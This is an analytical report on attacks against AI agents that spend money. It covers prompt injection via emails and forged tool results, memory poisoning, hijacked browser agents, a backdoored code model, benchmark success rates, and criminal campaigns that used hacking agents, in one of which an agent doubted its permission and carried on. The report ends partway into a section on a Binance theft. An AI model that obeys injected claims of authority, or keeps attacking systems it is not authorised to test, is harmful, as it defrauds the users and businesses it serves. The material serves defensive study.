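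The most direct flaw is that CoralOS doesn't verify who owns the wallet it is about to pay. When it hires an agent from another server, it asks that server for a cryptocurrency wallet address and prepares a payment to whatever address comes back. Louck set up a rogue server that returned an attacker's address, and CoralOS accepted it. A more careful model would not have helped, because ordinary software requested the address and used it. Louck calls such flaws structural, to distinguish them from attacks that depend on fooling a model.

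Fetch.ai's agents find one another through a central directory, and the software didn't verify the directory's answers. Louck impersonated the directory and diverted a message containing a dummy payment credential to an attacker's address. Diverting real traffic would be harder, because the attacker would first need to hijack the directory's internet address.

Other flaws involve timing. A system can approve two payments before it records either, so two $4,000 requests can both pass against a $5,000 allowance. Louck tested this with two processes that shared a single-use payment token. With a gap of 0.1 milliseconds between checking the token and marking it as used, both processes spent it in 30 percent of trials. With a 2-millisecond gap, the rate was 57 percent, and when the processes were exactly synchronized, it was 100 percent.

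Louck also combined three CoralOS flaws in a single run. A false marketplace listing introduced a malicious payment agent, a session secret leaked into the server's logs within 138 milliseconds, and a rogue server supplied the attacker's wallet address. The listing contained an instruction to pay the attacker, which had a success rate of 0% to 100% depending on which of the eight models Louck tested. The attack using the false wallet address didn't depend on the model.

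No money moved in these experiments. The wallet attack stopped before the transfer because Louck could not get enough free coins on the test network. The evidence on AP2 is less direct, because Louck found 13 of the 14 flaws in Google's sample code only by analyzing the code. Three of the 14 don't occur in Google's other version of the code, and a payment company that writes its own software might avoid many of them. But Louck traces three to the AP2 specification itself, including a failure to enforce limits on who receives the money, and those would be harder to avoid.

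Google's bug bounty program for open-source software declined the AP2 reports. CoralOS and Fetch.ai had not responded when Louck published the study in July, although a newer version of CoralOS had fixed one flaw. The attacks assume default settings, which don't limit payments to a list of approved destinations. Adding such a list would make a false wallet address much less useful to an attacker.

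### Stolen tokens and hijacked accounts

An attacker who steals an agent's payment token may be able to spend the user's money without controlling the agent. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) gives the example of a user's agent that passes a payment token to a booking agent to arrange a vacation. A2A, Google's standard for messages between agents, set no strict limit on how long such a token could last. If it stayed valid for days, anyone who obtained a copy could try to use it for other payments. The paper proposes tokens that expire within five minutes and specify the amount and the recipient.

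An attacker can also get an agent to grant new access. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), text on a web page led browser agents to approve access that was not part of their task. Many prompt injections fail because the agent has to complete a long series of steps. This one needed only a single button press or form, and the agents completed it in every undefended run of the main test. Access granted this way can remain after the browsing session ends.

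*One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider*, by the security company Zenity, describes a flaw in ChatGPT's tool for building workplace agents that let the company create a new agent inside a victim's account. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. One click by an employee gave the attacker an agent with access to whatever that employee had already connected, such as email, files and Slack. The agent could keep working long after the click. If this happened to the clerk in the invoice business, deleting the phishing email would leave the rogue agent in place, still reading the suppliers' messages.

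Attackers can also exploit browser agents, which work inside accounts where the user is already logged in. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that any other extension in the same browser could start one of nine built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. According to The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026), Claude's extension required a click but didn't check that a person had made it. Another extension could fake the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, silently if the user had turned on a mode that skips confirmations. Manifold reported the flaw in May and found that it could still be exploited eight releases later.

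CTech reported in August that Zenity had demonstrated similar takeovers through ordinary messages. A malicious email led Claude in Chrome to share a user's Google Drive with an attacker. Researchers also used a calendar invitation to take control of a password manager account through Perplexity's Comet browser. Losing control of a password manager can be worse than losing any one account, because it may also hold the user's bank login.

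### Poisoned memory, tools and models

Many personal agents keep notes between conversations, and an attacker who can add a false note can wait for the agent to use it. Microsoft (2026) calls this memory poisoning and explains that the agent treats the planted material as the user's own preferences. In the invoice business, an email in June might plant a false note that the box supplier has changed banks. When the supplier sends a genuine invoice in July, the agent pays it to the criminal's account. Checking the July invoice would reveal nothing wrong, though a human clerk might remember where the new account number came from.

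Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether one email could make an agent store a false memory, not reveal it to the user and act on it in a later session. Their attack met all three conditions in 87.5 percent of 56 test cases on OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, running GPT-5.4. The researchers had practiced on their own imitation of such an agent, since a real attacker would get only one attempt and no feedback. They also assumed that users rarely look at an agent's memory files, which seems realistic. The Next Web reports that in a trial with a live inbox, the emails passed normal spam filters and the agent saved the attacker's instructions in more than half of cases.

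Attackers can also target an agent's tools. A model reads a tool's description to decide when to use it, so anyone who can edit the description can influence that decision. Even without an attacker, tools may change after the owner approves them. The security firm PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and 931 of them changed within six weeks. The Next Web reports that the Dropbox connector grew from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, including four that could. A business that approved the earlier version might have delegated the power to delete its files without deciding to.

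In the fourth July finding, the fault was in the model itself. Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep trained a freely downloadable model to write code with a hidden security hole. This took ten examples, about an hour and less than £75. A company that used such a model to write its payment software could give thieves a way in, and the model would show no outward sign of the problem. The Next Web argues that in all four July findings the model works properly and the fault lies in what surrounds it, which fits the forged click and the changing connectors but not Semgrep's model.

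## How often do attacks on agents succeed in tests?

Published success rates for attacks on AI agents range from zero to more than 90 percent. Some of that spread comes from real differences between models, but much of it comes from how researchers run the tests. An attacker who gets one try with a prepared message succeeds far less often than one who can keep rewriting it. Researchers also count different outcomes as a success, from a model requesting any payment to money reaching the wrong account.

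### The APort Vault study

Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, measured how often attackers could get an agent to pay a recipient its policy didn't allow, with and without an authorization check. The attacks came from a public contest, opened in March 2026, in which participants chatted with an agent at a simulated bank and tried to make it send such a payment. The prizes totaled $6,500, including $5,000 for the hardest level, which nobody won. After removing empty entries and a few that contained personal information, Uchibeke had 4,371 attacks from 1,128 sessions. Each session was one participant's attempt to beat the bank and could include several attacks.

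Uchibeke then replayed the attacks on 14 models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One version used only the participant's final message, and another used the whole conversation. Uchibeke ran both versions with and without a check that compared each requested transfer with the bank's policy. The model, messages and payment tool stayed the same, so the check was the only deliberate difference. Nearly 226,000 of about 245,000 planned runs finished.

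The contest had five levels, each with its own payment policy. Uchibeke replayed each attack only at its original level.

| Level | What the policy allowed | Runs with a payment request, no check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $50,000 to anyone | 10.9% |
| 2 | Up to $2,500 to three approved recipients | 3.0% |
| 3 | Up to $500 to one approved recipient, with a daily cap | 0.1% |
| 4 | Up to $1,000 to one approved recipient, with caps and a required audit code | 79.4% |
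| 5 | No payments | 25.3% |

### Why a payment request is not yet a failure

The 79.4 percent at Level 4 is less alarming than it looks because the agent's instructions at that level told it to process transfers with a valid audit code, an approved recipient and an amount within the limit. The account history showed earlier payments to the approved recipient, and a verification tool confirmed the address. An agent that paid this recipient was following its instructions. Across Levels 2 to 4, 99.4 percent of requests named an approved recipient.

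At these levels, Uchibeke therefore counts a failure only when money reaches a recipient the policy forbids. This happened in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check, or about one in 550, and in none of the 69,297 runs with it. Some runs finished in only one of the two conditions. Among the 68,970 pairs that finished in both, there were 105 failures without the check and none with it.

The check reached zero while refusing only 187 of the 25,640 transfers the models requested, 148 of them because the recipient wasn't approved. Of the runs with the check, 25,370 still included a successful payment.

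A payment to an approved recipient can still be a loss. If an attacker persuaded the invoice agent to pay an approved supplier for boxes that nobody ordered, the payment would go through. Uchibeke didn't assess whether the approved payments were legitimate, so the 140 failures don't include every successful manipulation.

Level 1 doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, because it allowed payments to anyone and so had no forbidden recipients. At Level 5 the agent had no permission to pay, but its instructions were to request transfers anyway and stated that a guard would stop them. Without the check, 5,362 of 22,320 runs included a payment, and most of these payments went to the bank's own addresses. With the check, none of 20,109 runs did. The Level 5 results show that the check worked, but not how easily an attacker can fool a model.

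### Two sessions produced half the failures

The 140 failures came from only 24 of the 790 sessions at Levels 2 to 4. One session produced 67, and two sessions produced half. One effective attack could add many failures because Uchibeke ran each attack on 14 models and in two versions.

In the most successful attack, participants sent text that looked like a result from the bank's own verification tool, and some models then treated the recipient as already verified. This attack was used in eight sessions and caused 112 of the 140 failures. It worked on seven of the 14 models, and almost only when the replay included the whole conversation.

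The failure rate depends heavily on who entered the contest. It would have been about half as high without the two most productive sessions, and a few more inventive participants could also have raised it.

The success rate also depends on whether it is counted by run or by session. The agent sent money to a forbidden recipient in 0.18 percent of runs, but 3 percent of sessions contained an attack that caused this on at least one model. A business that uses a single model and faces a persistent attacker would probably want a figure between the two.

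Attacks that worked on one model often failed on others, and no attack at these levels succeeded against more than five of the 14 models. Switching models might therefore stop a known attack, but the new model could be vulnerable to different attacks.

### What a zero proves

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If 0.38 percent of all possible sessions could defeat the check, the chance of seeing none of them in 790 sessions would be 0.9962 to the power of 790, or about 5 percent. A higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so Uchibeke gives 0.38 percent as the upper bound, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A quick way to get this figure is to divide 3 by the number of independent trials.

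Replays from one session share the same ideas and often the same wording, so they are not independent trials, and dividing by all 69,297 runs would give a misleadingly low bound of 0.004 percent. Even the bound of 0.38 percent assumes that future attackers will resemble the contestants, but someone trying to empty a company's account may work much harder than a contestant competing for part of $6,500.

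The statistics alone don't show that the check is better than a good model. Five of the 14 models made no forbidden transfers even without it, and that record over the same sessions supports nearly the same bound on the failure rate. The better reason to trust the check is that it doesn't use the conversation as input, so a forged receipt can't affect its decision. If the code is correct and every payment passes through it, no payment can reach a forbidden recipient, which makes the absence of forbidden transfers with the check less surprising. The study mainly confirms that the code worked under attack while permitted payments continued.

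Uchibeke acknowledges that such a check can fail if the policy is wrong or too broad, or if an attacker finds a way around it. An attacker could do this by changing a supplier's stored account number, for example. The study included no ordinary customers, so it does not estimate how often the check would block a payment the owner wanted.

Uchibeke designed, ran and analyzed the study and also founded APort Technologies, which sells the approach under test, so there is a clear conflict of interest. Uchibeke has released the results and the scoring code, so other researchers can recount the failures. The main result also depends on recorded transfers rather than anyone's opinion, which was sensible because one of the two AI judges that read the transcripts missed 35.6 percent of the confirmed failures. But the bank was a simulation with one payment tool.

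### Prompt injection results for leading models

The contestants talked directly to the bank's agent, whereas someone who forges an invoice has to reach the agent through a document. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, tested this indirect route with 97 tasks and 629 security cases, but its creators wrote the attacks. More recent tests use stronger attacks, and some let the attacker adapt.

OpenAI's recent models resist direct attacks much better than indirect ones. According to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an analysis by the German consultancy ctsd, GPT-6 Astra resists 99.99 percent of direct injections but fails in 8.5 percent of scenarios where the attack arrives in material such as an email, PDF or web page, compared with 4.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted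 99.99 percent of direct attacks but failed against 2.87 percent of indirect ones. An agent that pays invoices would mostly face indirect attacks.

Anthropic's main results come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. TechFeed describes it as 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios that involve coding, using tools and operating a screen. The attacks are fixed, so they can't adapt to the model under test. Against Opus 5, 0.2 percent of single attempts succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, ranks Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark.

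Opus 5 did even better as a browser agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. If the scenarios were independent, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the attack success rate would be about 2.3 percent (3 divided by 129), but attackers can choose situations that the test left out. Zenity's demonstration against Claude in Chrome, made public in August, shows that attacks on this kind of product can work, although Zenity may have used an older model.

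Other tests have produced much higher rates. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard with results from May 2026, lists success rates of 10.7 percent against Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6 against Kimi K2.5, 27.2 against GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.8 against GLM-5 and 29.6 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models are older than Opus 5 and GPT-6, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from better models and how much from an easier test. For Opus 5, ctsd gives a rate of 4.8 percent and Gray Swan gives 0.2 percent, which suggests that the test matters a great deal.

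The outside testers have some ties to the developers. Anthropic helped develop the Gray Swan benchmark, along with government AI institutes in the UK and the US. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the report on a large public prompt injection competition run by Gray Swan (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Involving several rivals makes it harder to design a test that favors one of them, but they all benefit from tests that show progress.

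### How attempts and adaptation change the rate

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table compares this formula with published results for four Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and cover a test in which the model operated a screen without extra safeguards. The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

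| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The actual success rates rise with more attempts, but less than the formula predicts, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. In some, an attack succeeds within a try or two, while in others almost every attack fails, so the scenarios left after the first few attempts are mostly hard ones.

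The type of task can affect whether an attack succeeds more than the number of attempts does. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a screen, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A company choosing a payment agent would therefore learn little from how well a model resists attacks in coding tests.

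Attackers who can revise their messages are harder to stop than those who use a fixed set. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) examines jailbreaks, which are attempts by a user to get a model to break its own rules. Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 stopped almost all attacks that disguised a harmful request in a fixed way. Most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's answers. Jailbreaks are not prompt injections, but this result is a reason to be careful with scores based on prepared attacks.

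Newer models are also better at resisting adaptive attackers. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive prompt injections succeeded 0.41 percent of the time against Fable 5 in coding tasks, down from 2.09 percent against Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

A criminal who emails forged invoices to a business has some of these advantages. Each extra invoice costs almost nothing to send, and the criminal knows one has worked when the money arrives. But the criminal doesn't usually learn why an invoice failed, and each failure gives the business a chance to notice the fraud. The realistic success rate is therefore probably higher than for a single prepared attack, but lower than for an attacker who gets detailed feedback after every try.

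### Manipulated buying agents

A dishonest seller can profit without any forbidden transfer if a customer's agent chooses to buy from them. Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, to study such choices. Customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, sometimes negotiate and then pay, while other agents answer for the businesses. Because the customers and businesses are synthetic, the researchers can compare each purchase with the best one available and measure how much a poor choice costs the customer.

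In the manipulation tests, some businesses made false claims about awards or popularity, and others used prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these tactics, but GPT-4o sent its payments to the manipulative businesses when they used prompt injection. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current products. The models also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly helped a seller much more than making a better offer. A seller could exploit this tendency without writing anything false.

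An authorization check wouldn't prevent these losses if the chosen shop was an approved one.

### The argument that agents may always be vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that better models won't solve the problem. The usual defense, separating instructions from data, doesn't help when an email contains a false claim instead of a command. In one of the paper's examples, a request for a travel refund mentions the department head's approval. The right response depends on whether the department head really approved it. An agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore the true ones.

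Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, to agents' actions. Under this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions people may share it. An attacker can succeed by misleading the agent about any one of these factors, for example by claiming that the user has given permission.

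The proof is short. Suppose the invoice business could receive the same email from its box supplier, which really has changed banks, or from a criminal. An agent with no other information has to treat both emails the same way, so it pays with the same probability *p* in both cases. It pays the criminal with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the supplier with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50 percent or more. A more intelligent model can't do better, because the email doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

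The experiments support part of this argument. The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause, with one version claiming authority the user hadn't given. Two Meta detectors that look for injections in text did little better than chance at telling the versions apart.

Training a model to resist prompt injection didn't help either. When the user had asked only for a summary and the incoming message claimed authority, Meta's Llama 3.3 sent an email in 54.0 percent of cases. A version with extra training against prompt injection did so in 88.2 percent.

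In one adaptive attack, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 emailed another copy, which worked as an email assistant, to try to make it send a message the user hadn't authorized. The attacker had three series of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7 percent of the scenarios, while the original emails succeeded in 0.67 percent. Most of the successful emails contained false evidence that the user had already given permission.

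The attacker had the unusual advantages of access to the assistant's instructions and another model's explanation of what had gone wrong after each failure. The assistant was also instructed to send emails without asking when this seemed appropriate. The researchers counted any unauthorized email as a success, though many would do less damage than an unauthorized payment.

But feedback can't explain the whole result, because the attacker's first email worked in 61.4 percent of cases. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3 percent of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. A criminal could therefore practice on one model and attack a business that uses another. The attacks in APort Vault carried over much less well, perhaps because the contestants had to get money to a forbidden recipient rather than just trigger an email.

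Some failures involved no attacker, and clearer instructions prevented most of them. In another experiment, a colleague's email contained one task the agent was allowed to do and one it wasn't. GPT-5.4 did the forbidden task in 34 percent of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user stated clearly that messages to outsiders needed approval, both rates fell to zero, and GPT-5.2's fell from 65 to 12 percent.

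Newer models may still have the weakness the paper describes, since a model can apparently get better at rejecting planted commands without getting better at questioning false claims of permission. Mythos 5.1 has the best result of any Anthropic model on the external injection benchmark, but Anthropic found that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

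The proof applies only when the agent can't tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge in an appendix that such pairs of situations may not exist in every system, and that trustworthy verification, where available, removes the problem. Payments offer many chances to verify. The invoice business can compare an account number with the one it has used for years, and it can require the owner's approval to arrive through a channel that outsiders can't write to. The agent can then tell the criminal's email from the owner's permission, however convincing the email's wording.

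Developers can also reduce losses without making every model's judgment perfect. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance is to design systems so that a successful manipulation has limited effects. In APort Vault, forged receipts fooled seven models, but none of the money reached a forbidden recipient when the check was on.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian respond that each form of verification covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new claims. This limits an agent that deals with strangers, because a new supplier has no payment history to check against. The invoice agent would have to leave such cases to the owner, who could call the supplier on a number from an independent source. If 20 of the year's 2,000 invoices came with new bank details, the owner would make 20 calls.

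## How has automation changed the cost of hacking?

A low success rate protects a business only if failed attempts cost the attacker money. Automated hacking, in which AI agents do most of the work of finding and exploiting weaknesses, has cut that cost to about $25 per company in one recent campaign and about $3 in another. Researchers know this from detailed records on the criminals' servers. These intrusions also threaten companies that have never used an AI agent, unlike the attacks described earlier, which target the victim's own agent.

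### One operator against hundreds of retailers

The security company Gambit recovered a server that a thief had been using to attack online retailers since July 2026. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, reports that the thief launched 105 attack projects between September 10 and 15. The thief's agents got into at least 27 companies in those six days, though some breaches went much deeper than others.

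Three open-source programs carried out most of the hacking campaign. Strix searched for weaknesses. Cairn took a target and a goal, such as administrator access, and kept trying for hours until it succeeded, ran out of time or was stopped. Hermes ran the campaign and also attacked some targets directly. The agents chose how to break in, and their methods mostly differed from victim to victim. Successful break-ins usually took less than a day.

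The operator typed 1,951 prompts to Hermes over 260 sessions, about 7.5 per session. Most were short instructions in Chinese, such as "read the vulnerability report and start". In another prompt, the operator asked whether a report contained anything worth pursuing. The operator mainly picked promising leads and decided what to do once the agents had access.

The thief took more than 600,000 unexpired card records, all from two companies. The agents also planted card-stealing scripts on shops' websites. Sela's summary mentions five such companies, while Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, reports 19 among the named victims and more than 100 other sites. At a bicycle retailer, the agents destroyed data while removing their traces. The thief gained nothing from destroying the data, so a victim can lose far more than the attacker makes.

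Gambit had the stolen card data and saw some of the scripts on live websites. For other breaches, it relied on logs and on the agents' reports of success, which can be wrong. Sela trusts the reports because the ones the team could check were accurate. Gambit sells security services, so it benefits when companies worry about attacks like these. Constantin notes that The Next Web did not independently verify the findings.

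The success rate is uncertain too. If each of the 27 companies was the target of a separate project, about a quarter of the 105 projects got into a company. But the thief had deleted the records of 57 projects, and after getting into a company would still have had much more to do to take its customers' cards.

### Payment processors at $3 a run

A payment processor handles card payments for many shops, so one breach can expose customers of shops that were not hacked themselves. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes the theft of 737,793 card numbers from three processors. SOCRadar, which sells security services, found the attacker's server open to the internet.

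The operator first screened 188 merchants' websites to find out which processors received full card details. Between November 17 and 25, the operator ran Strix 28 times against 26 payment and affiliate companies. *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 24 of these runs cost $75.77 in total, or just over $3 each. The operator's single prompt described the job as an authorized security assessment. Strix's output briefly raised doubt about whether it had permission to test the target, but it carried on. It reported more than 100 weaknesses, three of them critical.

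About 74 percent of the card numbers came from one Spanish payment platform. Of all the stolen cards, 400,250 had not expired and 184,965 came with their security codes.

The $3 runs only found and confirmed weaknesses. SOCRadar has medium confidence that Cairn's agents then extracted the cards, so it is less clear how much a person did at that stage. SOCRadar based its account entirely on the attacker's files and has not named the victims. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) adds that SOCRadar had not seen the cards for sale, although the thief had arranged them in the format that card-selling sites use.

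Some of the automation appears to have achieved nothing. The operator generated about 130 million username and password combinations for payment and betting sites, but the surviving logs contain no successful login from them.

One person could be behind both campaigns, since both operators used Strix and Cairn and neither security company has identified anyone. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed AI Assisted Mass Exploitation and Credential Harvesting* (2026) describes another AI-assisted operation, with more than 900 confirmed compromises. Its operator collected credentials for payment platforms, cloud services and AI providers, then sorted them by usefulness. If a company stores its payment agent's credential on an exposed server, an attacker could steal it this way without sending the agent a message. Panwar's *AI Agent Driven Offensive Operation Crypto Wallet Credential Compromise*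 describes another operator, who ran a fleet of AI coding agents against cryptocurrency organizations.

Researchers mostly learn about criminals who fail to secure their own servers, and AI may be making such failures more common. Hackread's *Misconfigured Server Run by Hackers Leaks 345,000 Stolen Credit Cards* attributes a leak at Jerry's Store, a market where criminals check whether stolen cards still work, to a mistake with an AI code editor. More careful operators could be doing better or worse than those whose servers leak.

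### What a breach costs

The $25 and $3 figures are averages per scan, and most scans don't end in a theft. A better measure is the operator's total spending divided by the number of companies breached.

Sela estimates that the retail campaign cost $12,000 to $18,000 in fees for AI models. That is $444 to $667 for each of the 27 known breaches from September. The real cost per breach is lower, because the same money also paid for attacks on at least tens of other victims. For the payment processors, Bureau of AI's *Hackers used Strix and Cairn AI tools to breach payment providers* reports total spending of $230.03 at OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. That is about $77 for each of the three processors that lost cards. The total may leave out the last four Strix runs, which used a model from another source.

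The retail thief spent at most about 3 cents on models for each stolen card, and the other operator spent less than a tenth of a cent for each unexpired card.

None of this includes the operator's time, which may be a large part of the true cost. If the retail thief spent five minutes reading the results and typing a reply for each of the 1,951 prompts, the work took about 163 hours, or four full-time weeks. At $30 an hour, that would add nearly $4,900.

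In late August, the thief used Strix to do 633 hours of scanning in 195 hours, or about eight days, by running several scans at once. A person working 40 hours a week would need almost 16 weeks to work that many hours. This comparison is rough, because an hour of scanning by Strix may achieve more or less than an hour of a skilled hacker's work.

Attacks on this scale are also no longer limited to well-funded groups. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool to attack roughly 30 organizations (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Less than a year later, the retail thief started 105 attack projects in under a week.

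### When an attempt pays

A hacking attempt is worth making when *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the probability of success, *V* is the proceeds and *c* is the cost of the attempt. The proceeds therefore have to be more than *c*/*p*.

| Chance of success | Proceeds needed at $25 an attempt | Proceeds needed at $3 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $12,500 | $1,500 |
| 2% | $1,250 | $150 |
| 20% | $125 | $15 |

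These thresholds are only illustrative. They use the cost of scanning a company, and nobody has measured how often a scan leads to stolen money. They also leave out the work of turning stolen data into spendable money. If a thief keeps only a tenth of what the victim loses, a $25 attempt with a 2 percent chance of success is profitable on average only if the victim loses more than $12,500.

Lower attack costs matter most for small businesses. Suppose an attack used to take $1,000 of a skilled person's time and had a 2 percent chance of success. Each success would have to bring in more than $50,000 for the attacker to profit, so few small firms would be worth attacking. If each attempt cost $25, one stolen payment of £1,000 from the invoice business would roughly cover the cost of the failed attempts. At $3 per attempt, it would cover them several times over.

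Smart contracts offer a cleaner test of the same condition. They are programs on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out by fixed rules, so a flaw in the code can let a stranger take the money directly. In *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025), Anthropic reported a test on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. The test ran on simulated copies of the blockchains, so nobody lost money.

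OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. GPT-5's 2,849 attempts cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. That came to $1,738 per flaw found, against an average value of $1,847, for a profit of $109 per flaw. If GPT-5 had found only one such flaw, the attempts would have lost money.

That margin is probably out of date, because the study also found that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70 percent over four generations of Claude models, and much stronger models have come out since.

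Attackers may also have an economic advantage over people who look for flaws in order to report them. Gervais and Zhou calculated in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (2025) that, if one contract in a thousand is vulnerable, scanning pays for an attacker once an exploit is worth $6,000, but for someone who reports flaws only once it is worth $60,000. The thresholds differ because a thief can take everything in the contract, while the reward for reporting a flaw is typically about a tenth of that. A contract's owner has more reason to scan it than an outsider who would report the flaw, since the owner could lose the full amount.

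### Cathedral and Anthropic

A well-defended company can still be exposed through the software it buys. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through other companies' sales, HR and IT software, and Chowdhary reports that they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Cathedral carried out the test under an Anthropic program that allows outsiders to test its systems and report what they find.

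Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, but said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

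The 12 hours may not be the whole effort. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. An attacker would have to pay for those days too, so any cost estimate should include them. Cathedral has also raised $160 million, which makes it a poor guide to what a lone criminal could do. Still, if Anthropic is right about the failed attempts, Cathedral's agents moved on to an easier target, as a sensible thief would.

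### Reasons for doubt

Cheap attacks haven't yet produced an obvious increase in stolen cards. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report 2025* counted more than 142 million stolen card records for sale on criminal marketplaces in 2025, down 19 percent from 2024. The two campaigns together stole about 1.3 million cards, equivalent to less than 1 percent of that total. But the count covers only 2025, before either campaign began, so it can't rule out a rise in 2026.

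Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, which suggests that criminals have little use for most of the new discoveries, or that defenders fix them in time.

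The number of newly found flaws doubled, so even if attackers exploited a constant 1.4 percent of them, the number exploited would have risen from fewer than 700 in 2025 to more than 1,400 in 2026. It may rise further, since attackers have had little time to use the most recent discoveries. The count also excludes ordinary mistakes, such as easily guessed database passwords and keys left in public code, which the payment processors' attacker partly relied on.

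AI developers' safeguards have made some difference. Sela found that the retail thief ran Hermes on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, because newer ones refused the requests. But the thief used cheap Chinese models for the other two programs, and the payment processors' attacker switched to a less restricted version of DeepSeek's model for the last four runs. As long as such substitutes are good enough, refusals by the leading models will inconvenience attackers without raising their costs much.

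Defenders can use the same tools, and Strix was originally made for security testing. Any of the 26 payment companies could have run it on its own systems for about $3, and would have had the advantage of knowing how those systems work. Acting on the results is harder. A company has to check each reported weakness, fix it without interrupting its customers' payments, and scan again whenever its software changes, while an attacker needs only one weakness that the company hasn't fixed yet.

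## What money has been lost so far?

Public records show few cases in which an AI agent lost money it had authority to spend. The two largest known cases, both cryptocurrency transfers, involved a combined loss of between $400,000 and $600,000. In one, someone manipulated the agent, and in the other, the agent made a mistake. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They used one of its internal AI tools, but might have succeeded without it. Counting that theft as a loss from delegating authority to AI agents would increase the total more than 10,000-fold.

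A loss results from delegation if it wouldn't have happened without the AI system's authority. Suppose twenty forged invoices reach the small invoice business in one morning and its agent pays them all. An owner who approved each payment might have paid the first two before becoming suspicious, so delegation caused the other eighteen losses. The card thefts from retailers and payment processors don't count as losses from delegation, because the AI agents in those cases belonged to the criminals.

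### The Binance theft

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, published its first report on the theft on November 3. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) summarizes the findings. Only a limited number of Binance's engineers have direct access to the wallets that hold its cryptocurrency, so the attackers first had to identify those engineers.

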